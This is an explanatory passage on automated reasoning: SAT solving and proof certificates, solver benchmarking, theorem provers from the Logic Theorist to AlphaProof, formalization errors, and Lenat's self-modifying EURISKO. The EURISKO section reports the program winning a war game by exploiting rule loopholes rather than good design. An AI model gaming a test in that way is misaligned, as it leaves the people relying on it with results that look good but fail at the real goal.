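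Local search often works better on real formulas, and some clause-learning solvers now use it as an aid. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) name it as one of several causes of a recent jump in solver performance. But local search alone can never show that a formula has no solution, because even if the count of unsatisfied clauses stays above zero, there may be a solution that the search hasn't found yet.

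### Proving that there is no solution

If a formula is satisfiable, the satisfying assignment is itself a certificate, a record that lets a simple program confirm the answer. An unsatisfiable formula has no such assignment, so in early competitions the organisers could expose a false "unsatisfiable" answer only if another solver found a solution. Some contests still have this problem. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition is a related contest with numerical constraints, and its *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) warns that an unsatisfiable answer in one track "is not reliable".

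Modern solvers can supply a proof by recording the clauses they learn. A separate program checks each clause by assuming that all its literals are false and propagating. To check ¬a ∨ ¬d, it assumes that Anna and Dan both come, derives that Eve must come, and reaches a conflict, which confirms the clause. The proof is complete when the solver derives the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. DRAT, a widely used proof format, also lets a solver delete clauses and add some that do not follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

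Each step of a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable is easy to check, but the proof can have an enormous number of steps. No known kind of certificate is short for every unsatisfiable formula.

A famous example is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for a solution. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that such a division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825.

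In the formula, each number has a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. Each triple adds two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, these are x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅, which prevents all three from being in the second group, and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅, which prevents all three from being in the first. One program split the problem into a million smaller ones, choosing the splits by testing how much each would simplify the formula. A clause-learning solver then worked on the parts. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

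| Task | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Check a valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 | One second |
| Find the proof that 7,825 is impossible | 35,000 processor hours |
| Check the proof | 16,000 processor hours |

The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, which was too large to share, so Heule and his colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate that lets others reconstruct it. Reconstruction takes another 13,000 processor hours. The check is exact, but anyone who starts from the certificate needs about 29,000 processor hours in total to confirm the result, more than four-fifths of the time the original search took.

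The failure of 7,825 has a short explanation, though it depends on facts that only a computer search has established. Every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Both 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² equal 7,825², so adding 7,825 to either group completes a triple.

Most proofs are much easier to handle. The main SAT competition has required proofs of unsatisfiability since 2013. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking a proof takes roughly as long as solving the formula. Solvers had 5,000 seconds per formula and checkers had 45,000. If the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved.

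### Faster computers and better algorithms

Faster computers are only part of the reason solvers have improved greatly. Fichte and colleagues tried to separate the effects of better software and faster hardware by running old and new solvers on old and new computers. Their main comparison tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on 200 formulas from competitions held in 2009 and 2012.

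| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The old solvers solved an average of 53 formulas on the old computer. The new computer alone raised this to 80, the new solvers alone raised it to 94, and both together raised it to 191. The combined gain of 138 formulas was about twice the sum of the separate gains of 27 and 41. Grasp gained almost nothing from 20 years of hardware progress. At least on these formulas, better algorithms made faster hardware more useful.

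The numbers depend heavily on the choice of formulas, since a set with more medium-difficulty formulas would show larger gains. Fichte and colleagues also needed formulas small enough for the old computer's memory, and they did not check the solvers' answers. New solvers on the old computer and old solvers on the new one each solved 124 formulas, counting every formula that at least one of the three solvers could solve. Fichte and colleagues cautiously concluded that progress in algorithms has been at least as important as progress in hardware.

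*30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) compares solvers from different years on the same hardware, so the differences in its results come entirely from the software. Of the 400 formulas in the 2022 competition, a 1997 version of Grasp solved seven, Chaff (2001) solved 47, MiniSat (2008) solved 190, and the 2021 competition winner solved 284. All four researchers had taken part in the competitions or helped to run them, so they had an interest in showing progress, but newer solvers also did better on formulas from 2002 and 2011.

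The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of what additional hardware can achieve now. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account by the research group that develops the parallel solver Mallob, gives these results:

| Solver | Processor cores | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sequential solver | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Mallob | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Mallob | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

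The 800-core version could use 32 times as much total processor time per formula as the sequential solver, and it solved 9% more formulas. Its main advantage was speed, since its time limit was 25 times shorter. The comparison is imprecise because the solvers and machines differed, but the result is consistent with a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially.

### Judging a change to a solver

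The old and new versions of a solver may both give correct answers, so a developer has to compare their running times on a set of benchmark formulas to tell whether a change was an improvement.

The SAT Competition (2026) ranks solvers by a score called PAR-2. This is the average running time per formula, with each unsolved formula counting as twice the time limit. If a solver spends a total of t seconds on the formulas it solves and leaves U of N formulas unsolved at a time limit of T seconds, its score is

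(t + 2TU)/N.

The 2025 winner solved 327 of 400 formulas and scored 2,265 seconds. The 73 unsolved formulas contributed 2 × 5,000 × 73/400 = 1,825 seconds, about four-fifths of the score. Repeating this test of one solver on a single processor would take about 150 hours, including 5,000 seconds on each unsolved formula.

The result is also uncertain, because a different selection of formulas could change the ranking. The runner-up solved 321 formulas, only six fewer than the winner. Suppose the winner solved 18 formulas that the runner-up could not, and the runner-up solved 12 that the winner could not. Two equally good solvers would split 30 such formulas at least this unevenly about 36% of the time.

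The selection of formulas may also favour one kind of solver. The 2023 winner solved 285 of that year's 400 formulas, while the 2022 winner solved only 232. But on the 2022 formulas, the 2023 winner solved 272 and the 2022 winner solved 281. The competition requires each team in its main track to contribute 20 new formulas, which makes it harder to tune a solver to old benchmarks but gives teams some influence over the test. The 2023 winner used a new version of a technique for rewriting formulas more compactly, and Biere and colleagues suspect that some teams submitted formulas that suited such techniques.

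Programs can also search for better values for a solver's many settings, such as how often it restarts its search and how many learned clauses it keeps. An automatic configuration tool proposes new values, runs the solver with them on a few training formulas, and compares the running times with those of the best settings so far. If the new values look promising, the tool tries them on more formulas before adopting them. One such tool, SMAC, uses the times it has already measured to predict which settings are worth trying next.

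Configuration tools can save time by stopping bad runs early. If the current settings solve ten formulas in a total of 100 seconds, and the new ones have used 100 seconds after six formulas, the tool can skip the other four. SATzilla, which won a prize at the 2012 SAT Challenge (*Results*, 2012), uses measured running times to predict which of several existing solvers will do best on a given formula, then runs that one.

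Good settings can greatly reduce computing time. In the Pythagorean triples project, Heule and his colleagues first estimated that the computation would take 300,000 processor hours. They then adjusted by hand the constants in the score that guided the splitting of the problem, and the total fell to 35,000 hours. A configuration tool searches for the same kind of gain automatically. The best constants were very different from the best ones for random formulas, so settings tuned on one type of problem may work poorly on another.

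Automatic configuration shows that a program can improve software by trial and error even when evaluation is slow, noisy and possibly biased. Changing a setting affects the solver's speed, but a separate checker can still verify its answers, so the risk is limited. The possible improvements are also limited, because people decide which settings exist, and clause learning came from researchers. Some developers now let AI write or tune parts of a solver. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* for 2026 include separate categories for such entries, which must meet the same certificate requirements as all the others.

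## Theorem proving: exact checking, weak guidance

A satisfiability solver works with a fixed list of variables, so its search is finite. A theorem prover usually has no such limit. It can keep deriving true statements from a few axioms forever, and almost all of them will be irrelevant to the theorem being proved. A finished proof is easy to check, but the steps derived during the search give little evidence of whether the program is getting closer to one.

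### What a proof checker does

A formal proof is a list of statements in a language with exact rules. Each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and the last line is the theorem. The following proof shows that a statement that implies its own negation must be false. The arrow means "implies".

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A ∨ A) → A | Axiom |
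| 2 | (¬P ∨ ¬P) → ¬P | Line 1 with ¬P in place of A |
| 3 | (P → ¬P) → ¬P | P → Q is defined as ¬P ∨ Q, so P → ¬P can replace ¬P ∨ ¬P |

To check line 2, a program replaces every A in line 1 with ¬P and compares the result with line 2, symbol by symbol. Line 3 requires a similar comparison. The check doesn't depend on what the statements mean or how someone found the proof.

The program that finds a proof may be huge and full of errors, but people need to trust only the program that checks it, so developers keep the checker small. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a slide from a project that collects test problems for theorem provers, says that a weak checker is more trustworthy because it approves only small steps.

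Many mathematicians now write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in checker called the kernel. They use tactics, small programs that each carry out part of an argument, such as simplifying an equation, so they rarely write out every step. The tactics produce a complete record of the proof, which the kernel checks. A faulty tactic can waste time, but a sound kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces.

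### The Logic Theorist

The three-line proof above comes from the Logic Theorist, which Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw designed in 1955 and 1956. Many people regard it as the first artificial intelligence program. Its task was to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

The program tried to derive each theorem from axioms and theorems it had already proved. It could substitute expressions for the variables in an axiom, replace part of a formula with something equivalent, or use detachment, the rule that A and A → B together give B. To prove B by detachment, it looked for an axiom or proved theorem of the form A → B and then tried to prove A. It could chain such steps together, working forwards from known theorems or backwards from the goal. In 1957 it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems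 in the book's second chapter, and one of its proofs was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's.

In *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) describes how he got the program running again by taking its code from a 1963 report and writing an interpreter for its extinct programming language. The program proved 16 of 23 theorems. The run took about 574,000 cycles, the basic steps of the language's imaginary machine, and finished in a few seconds on a laptop. Shrager estimates that the original computer would have needed hours.

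The program had a limit of 20,000 cycles per theorem, after which it could finish its current subproblem but not start another. Shrager reports no runs with a higher limit, so his results do not show whether the program failed on the other seven theorems for lack of time. This would be easy to test, because seven failed attempts with a limit a hundred times higher would take about 14 million cycles. That is 24 times the length of the whole run, but it should still take only minutes. The test would also have to raise the separate limits of 50 subproblems and 50 substitutions per theorem.

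One of the failures suggests that time was not the only problem. The program did not prove ¬P → (P → Q), although it had proved the theorem just before it in the list, P → (P ∨ Q). Replacing P with ¬P in that theorem gives ¬P → (¬P ∨ Q), and the definition of the arrow turns this into the missing theorem. A checker could verify both steps immediately, but the program had no reliable way to choose them.

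The Logic Theorist also saved each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. In the revived run, it used P → (P ∨ Q) to prove that P is equivalent to P ∨ P. Every saved theorem was certain to be true, but the program did not test whether it was worth saving. Useless theorems took time because the program had to compare them with each new goal.

### Resolution and the Robbins problem

In 1965 John Alan Robinson published resolution, a rule that became the basis of many later theorem provers. The guest-list solver used a simple case of it when it combined two clauses to derive that Anna and Dan could not both come.

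Robinson's rule also works for statements about every member of a group. Suppose every guest brings a gift, which a prover can write as ¬guest(x) ∨ gift(x). If Anna is a guest, the prover matches x with Anna and derives gift(Anna). To prove a theorem, the prover assumes the theorem is false and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

If the theorem follows from the axioms, a prover that tries every possible step will eventually find a contradiction, but nobody can predict how long this will take. If the theorem does not follow, the search may never end. Given that everyone has a mother, for example, a program can derive facts about Anna's mother, her mother's mother, and so on without limit. The number of clause pairs also grows quickly, from about 500,000 with 1,000 clauses to about 50 million with 10,000.

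Every clause a resolution prover derives follows from its assumptions, even if it is useless, so the prover has no warning sign like a satisfiability solver's conflicts. Programmers therefore rely on rough rules about what to try first. A common one is to prefer short clauses, because the prover is looking for the empty clause.

Equations need a similar rule, called paramodulation, which replaces part of one equation by using another. It led to one of the best-known successes of automated proof. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to derive all of it. Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms in a sum do not matter. Herbert Robbins conjectured that the third could be replaced by a simpler one:

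n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Here x + y stands for "x or y", and n(x) for "not x". Robbins and Huntington could not prove this, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later studied the problem. McCune (1996) announced in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that his program EQP had found a proof on 10 October 1996. The successful search took about eight days on an IBM RS/6000 computer and used about 30 megabytes of memory.

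EQP's guidance was simple. It discarded any equation with a weight above 70, where weight is roughly the number of symbols. It alternated between processing the lightest pair of equations and the pair that had waited longest, so it favoured short equations but eventually reached the others. EQP also treated x + y and y + x as the same expression, so it didn't have to derive many rearrangements.

People supplied the rest of the guidance. In the early 1980s Steve Winker had proved by hand, with some insight from computer searches, that it would be enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). EQP only had to show that such elements exist. It assumed that n(x + y) never equals n(x) and derived a contradiction from Robbins's equation. Mathesis Universalis (1997) quotes McCune's statement that the proof was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". The user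 ran the program many times, studied the output and adjusted the settings. In *A Case Study in Automated Theorem Proving*, McCune also reports several long searches before Otter, another of his provers, proved a hard theorem about groups. He writes that the formulation of the problem and the search strategy played a key role.

Checking the Robbins proof was much simpler than finding it. EQP could not write out its proof in enough detail for a checker, so McCune used it to guide Otter to a proof of the same theorem. A very simple program then checked Otter's proof.

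A computer a thousand times faster could repeat EQP's eight-day search in less than 12 minutes, and its user could try many more settings, but the extra speed would not have produced Winker's shortcut. Faster hardware helped theorem provers most when someone had already pointed the search in a good direction, which is one reason the provers' progress was uneven.

Guidance is weak because an unfinished proof is hard to score. The number of goals left to prove is a poor measure, because replacing one hard goal with three easy ones may be progress, and a single remaining goal may be as hard as the original theorem or even false. A checker can confirm that a lemma (a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one) is true, but the lemma's usefulness depends on proofs the program has not found yet. A chess program's scores are often wrong too, but they are usually a better guide to which side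 is ahead than a theorem prover's scores are to its progress.

### Learning guidance from checked proofs

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, uses a neural network that learned to estimate how many steps remain in an unfinished proof (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The network reads the current goals and assumptions in Lean and also suggests tactics to try. A search program then tries the tactics in Lean and discards those that fail.

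At each state s, the search chooses the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c(s) π(a|s)^(1/τ) √(Σ N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1).

The first term is high when a proof seems close. If k is the estimated number of steps left, Q equals γ^(k−1), where γ is a constant below one. With γ = 0.9, a goal estimated to be five steps from completion would score 0.66, and one estimated to be 20 steps away would score 0.14. The second term encourages the search to explore. It depends on π(a|s), the probability that the network assigned to the tactic, and on N(s,a), the number of times the search has tried it. The sum covers all tactics b available at that state. The constant τ controls how closely the search follows the network's suggestions, and c(s) controls how much it explores.

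Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need proofs. The search then tends to work first on the part that looks hardest, and it scores the whole goal by that part. This makes sense because proving the easy parts helps little if the hard one cannot be proved.

The network learned in several stages:

1. It trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples of proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main library.
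2. A language model translated about one million problems into Lean. It produced several versions of each, for a total of about 80 million formal statements.
3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. It gave priority to new problems and to those it could solve only some of the time, and it searched for longer after a failure.
4. The network trained on the proofs and disproofs that Lean had confirmed, and the system ignored failed attempts. The improved network then guided the next searches.

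The last stage provides the missing score. Once a proof is complete, the program can count the steps that remained at each point, so the network can learn to predict that number for unfinished proofs. TD-Gammon used the exact result of each backgammon game in much the same way. The estimates are still approximate, and the network learns them only from problems the system solved.

Guidance improved greatly. The final network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, with only 300 search steps per problem. According to Hubert and colleagues, earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search.

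Extra computing power then improved the results further. A TPU is a Google chip for machine learning, and the budgets below are averages per problem:

| Computing time | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a competition for university students, and the IMO set leaves out geometry. For the two larger budgets, AlphaProof used the extra computation for training as well as longer search. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and the network trained on them before returning to the original.

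These gains required a lot of computation. The first increase in the table, from two minutes to 12 hours, multiplied computing time by 360 and raised the score on each test by about 11 percentage points. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days and translating the problems took another 100,000, a total that would occupy a single chip for almost 500 years. Results also varied by subject. With the most computing time, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

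At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each problem took it two to three days, much longer than the contest allows. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Hubert and many of his colleagues worked for Google DeepMind, so they had an interest in the outcome, but because Lean checked the proofs, readers can rely much less on their word that the proofs are valid.

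### Machine-checked mathematics in late 2026

AlphaProof worked inside Lean throughout. Other systems write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so experts must look for mistakes until a person or program translates the proofs into a form a checker can test. In February 2026 the AI company OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but one that OpenAI had found convincing was wrong.

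Lean can do part of this work for experts. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to the company, developing the solution took 88 hours, and translating it into formal language and verifying it took 17 hours.

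On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (The Free Press Journal) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that each result took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. If these claims are right, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given.

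About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain problems. A day after releasing the manuscripts, it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. A complete formal check would catch a mistake like this, because the faulty step would not follow from the lines before it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair proofs and others to correct claims or clarify assumptions.

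Experts have to judge the rest, which takes much longer than running a checker. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, thought seven were relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of formalized results at about 42%. It cited the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expected most of the work to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

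### What a checker cannot confirm

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot confirm that the formal statement says what a mathematician meant.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Someone translating it into Lean might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and the checker would accept a valid one-line disproof of the formal statement, even though it wouldn't disprove Fermat's theorem. A translator can also make a theorem too easy to prove by adding assumptions that contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction.

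Such mistakes were common in AlphaProof's training data. Before the 2024 IMO, Hubert and colleagues tested their translation system on 50 past IMO problems, and a panel of Lean experts judged the results. The system's first answer was correct for 60% of the problems but for only a third of those in combinatorics. The mistranslations did little harm to training, because a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise in formal proof. For the contest, experts translated the problems by hand.

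When experts had already written a correct translation of a problem, Hubert and colleagues could test another one automatically by using AlphaProof to try to prove the two equivalent. This test does not work for new problems, which have no trusted translation.

A mistranslation introduces bias rather than noise, because the checker will accept a proof of the wrong statement every time. If a program translates a hard problem in many ways and keeps whichever version it can prove, it will tend to favour mistakes that make the problem easier.

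A person can look for these mistakes by comparing the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, without reading the proof. This is usually much less work than checking the whole argument, but it requires someone who knows both Lean and the subject. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's release four days after it appeared, nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

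## EURISKO: a program that rewrote its own heuristics

A proof checker can decide whether a proof is valid, but there is no such test for whether a mathematical idea is worth studying. In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, wrote a program called AM (Automated Mathematician) that had to make this judgement.

According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as set equality and union, and several hundred heuristics. Some heuristics proposed new concepts, and others rated how interesting a concept was. AM tried each new concept on examples and looked for patterns in the results.

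One heuristic was to loosen any test that rarely came out true. Two sets chosen at random are rarely equal, so AM loosened its test for equality, as Lenat (1983) explains in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*. The original procedure repeatedly removed a matching element from both sets and reported that they were equal if both became empty. The new version removed an element from each set whether or not the two matched, so it tested whether the sets were the same size.

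This led AM to numbers, and then to addition, multiplication and divisors. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, which led AM to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM then proposed that every number has only one factorisation into primes, which is a basic theorem of arithmetic, and that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

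After about 200 discoveries, Johnson reports, AM's hit rate fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, as it defined such things as numbers that are both odd and even. AM's heuristics suited sets better than numbers. Lenat added some heuristics for numbers, but the hit rate rose only slightly. AM also could not tell in advance that unique factorisation would matter more to mathematics than Goldbach's conjecture.

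### Heuristics as data

Lenat concluded that a program like AM needed to find new heuristics for itself. He began work on EURISKO in 1976, and his first idea was to make heuristics one more subject for the program to explore.

Lenat, in *EURISKO*, explains that the program stored every concept as a unit, a record with labelled slots. These are some of the slots in the unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game:

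| Slot | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | Offensive weapon, defensive weapon, physical object | The categories the gun belongs to |
| AttackInfo | Name of another unit | Where to find details of the gun's attacks |
| Worth | 100, originally 500 | How useful the gun is on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400, originally 500 | How useful the unit has been to EURISKO |
| MyCreator | Lenat | The person or heuristic that created the unit |

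Both scores run from 0 to 1,000. The gun's Worth fell because simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to withstand it. Its MyWorth fell because EURISKO had spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and found nothing useful.

Heuristics were units too, with slots for their conditions, their actions and their Worth. One of them was to take any function with two inputs of the same kind and study what happens when the inputs are identical. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. In the war game, it led to the idea of using warships as the fleet's fuel tankers. EURISKO could derive this heuristic from a more general one, which looked for pairs of slots that could hold the same type of value and wrote a new heuristic about the cases where the values were equal.

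EURISKO chose a topic, such as games or number theory, then a task from that topic's agenda, then the heuristics that might help with the task. It rated tasks by the reasons for doing them. Before starting the top task, it checked whether those reasons still held, and moved the task down the agenda if its new rating was lower than the next task's. After working on a task, it recorded how much time and memory the task had used and which heuristics had succeeded. If the task failed, EURISKO usually put it back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

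EURISKO stored even this control procedure as units so that it could change the procedure. Lenat reports that these changes always caused bugs.

### One change to a heuristic

Lenat describes, from beginning to end, one change EURISKO made to itself, involving a heuristic called H12. As usual in EURISKO, H12 had a quick check of whether it might apply to a task, in a slot called IfPotentiallyRelevant, and a slower check of whether it did.

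EURISKO had used H12 many times. Another of its heuristics was to generalise any operation with a long record of success. Heuristics count as operations, so EURISKO added generalising H12 to its agenda. When it reached the task, several heuristics provided ways to do it. One of them changed the AND that joined the conditions in H12's quick check to an OR. EURISKO saved the result as a new heuristic, H12′.

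The new heuristic passed its quick check much more often, but it passed the slow check no more often than before. Suppose the quick check has two independent conditions, each true 10% of the time. Joining them with AND lets through 1% of tasks, while joining them with OR lets through 19%, so the program would run the slow check 19 times as often without finding more tasks that pass it. The quick check also did not become noticeably faster.

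EURISKO classed the change as a mistake and deleted H12′. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake:

- never replace AND with OR in a condition of a heuristic;
- never generalise the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of a heuristic;
- never change the main connective in any slot.

A single failure was weak evidence for such sweeping rules, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results in detail. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

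EURISKO could evaluate this change because the effects were easy to count. H12′ took the same actions as H12, so the program only had to compare how often each passed its checks and how long the checks took. In a similar successful change, R26, a heuristic that tended to set off a lot of slow work, operated on itself and produced a version that first checked whether there was plenty of processor time. The new version's Worth rose while the original's fell, and EURISKO eventually archived the original.

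Most changes to a heuristic's actions are harder to judge, because they affect which concepts it creates, and the program has to decide whether those concepts are better. Many changes had no effect. Lenat writes that a surprising fraction of EURISKO's attempts to generalise heuristics produced new ones that behaved just like the originals.

### Fleets with a battle as the test

EURISKO had its best-known success in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits and then send them into battle. Players have to choose about 50 features for each ship, such as armour, engines and weapons, and a fleet can contain up to 100 ships. With ten options per feature, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship.

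Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun and some smaller weapons. The game's designers had analysed the rules by computer and concluded that a fleet of about this kind was best.

EURISKO changed the fleet, discarded versions that broke the game's rules and simulated battles between the rest. Each battle took between two and 30 minutes. The program then looked for differences between the two fleets and wrote several general rules that would each have favoured the winner. If the winning fleet had both more ships and thicker armour, for example, either difference might explain the result. EURISKO checked the competing rules against earlier battles. If more than one fit those battles, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The rules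 that did well guided later changes to the fleet.

The test did not always produce a clear ranking, because fleet A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. When this happened, EURISKO kept all the rules involved, gave them a lower Worth, and tried a very different design. It also tested fleets mainly against its own earlier designs. Like Stockfish's developers, it therefore risked finding improvements that worked only against those designs, but the tournaments provided an outside check.

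By 1982 EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours of processor time on the game. According to Johnson, it ran about 10,000 battles to develop its first winning fleet. If most of the processor time went into these battles, each took just under eight minutes on average.

EURISKO entered a fleet of 96 ships in the 1981 national tournament. About 75 were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle against 20 large ships, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of EURISKO's ships and five of the enemy's. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. Most opponents surrendered early, and EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

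The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that no reasonable enemy could hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when the only ship left in a bad fleet was a lifeboat that survived round after round. A losing player could leave the small ship in front while repairing the others, then start the battle again. In the final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who did some calculations and gave up without fighting.

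Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the game's rules. For example, when an attack hit a ship's crew, the rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough.

Such tricks are useless in a real navy. The simulation reliably tested whether a fleet could win the game, but it was a biased test of naval design, and a longer search would have found more loopholes. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so the loopholes did not bother him. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but EURISKO won again with a fleet made up mostly of fast ships with no armour. According to Johnson, the organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if EURISKO entered and won in 1983.

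The second victory is also the best evidence that EURISKO had learned useful heuristics as well as a good design. Many of its specific rules had become useless, but most of its general ones still worked. One of these was to choose values that were nearly, but not quite, extreme. EURISKO used it to quickly design a ship with almost no defences that turned out to be important in the 1982 final. Lenat told Johnson that the final version of the rules came out only about a week before the tournament, and that a week would not have been enough in the first year.

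Lenat did some of the evaluation himself. After about every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run, he reviewed EURISKO's results. He deleted heuristics he considered wrong or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. Over 1,300 hours, that would mean about a hundred reviews. EURISKO produced all the unusual designs but sometimes undervalued them. For example, it arrived more or less by chance at fighters that could travel to the battle without a carrier, and did not rate the idea highly.

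Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the 1981 victory and EURISKO with 40%. He believed neither could have won alone, but he didn't test this by reporting a run without his reviews. The reviews would also limit the benefit of a faster computer. A machine a thousand times as fast would finish 12 hours of work in 43 seconds, and if the program still needed a review after that much work, it would spend nearly all its time waiting for Lenat.

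### Mathematics and chip design

In mathematics, EURISKO could test a pattern on examples, but it had no equivalent of a battle to show whether the pattern was interesting, so it relied on its own heuristics to judge that. Lenat started it with about 200 concepts from set theory and number theory. In about 500 hours it considered another thousand and, using these heuristics, rated 200 of them as interesting. People who later looked at those 200 agreed.

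Only 11 of the 200 were valuable new heuristics, and another seven were useful new kinds of slot. One new heuristic was to look for a fast way to calculate the inverse of a function before using the inverse even once. EURISKO wrote it after finding that multiplication was quick but listing all the factorisations of a number was slow. This is sensible advice for many kinds of calculation, but Lenat reports that EURISKO found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had needed.

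He suggests that mathematicians may have left little for such a program to find in these subjects, or that he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly. EURISKO may also have lacked a good way to recognise a powerful mathematical heuristic. The run does not show which of these explanations apply.

In chip design, EURISKO searched for three-dimensional arrangements of metal and semiconductor that would make useful electronic components. It generated an arrangement, worked out how its outputs depended on its inputs, and compared the result with functions it had stored. A new device was worth saving if it was, for example, smaller, faster or easier to make than existing ones, even if it was slightly worse in other ways.

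These calculations could not show whether a device was practical, so Lenat worked with James Gibbons, a Stanford professor and expert in the field. Gibbons soon decided that EURISKO was designing devices in too much physical detail. The program switched to planning only the paths current would take, and Gibbons could then look for a way to build the promising designs.

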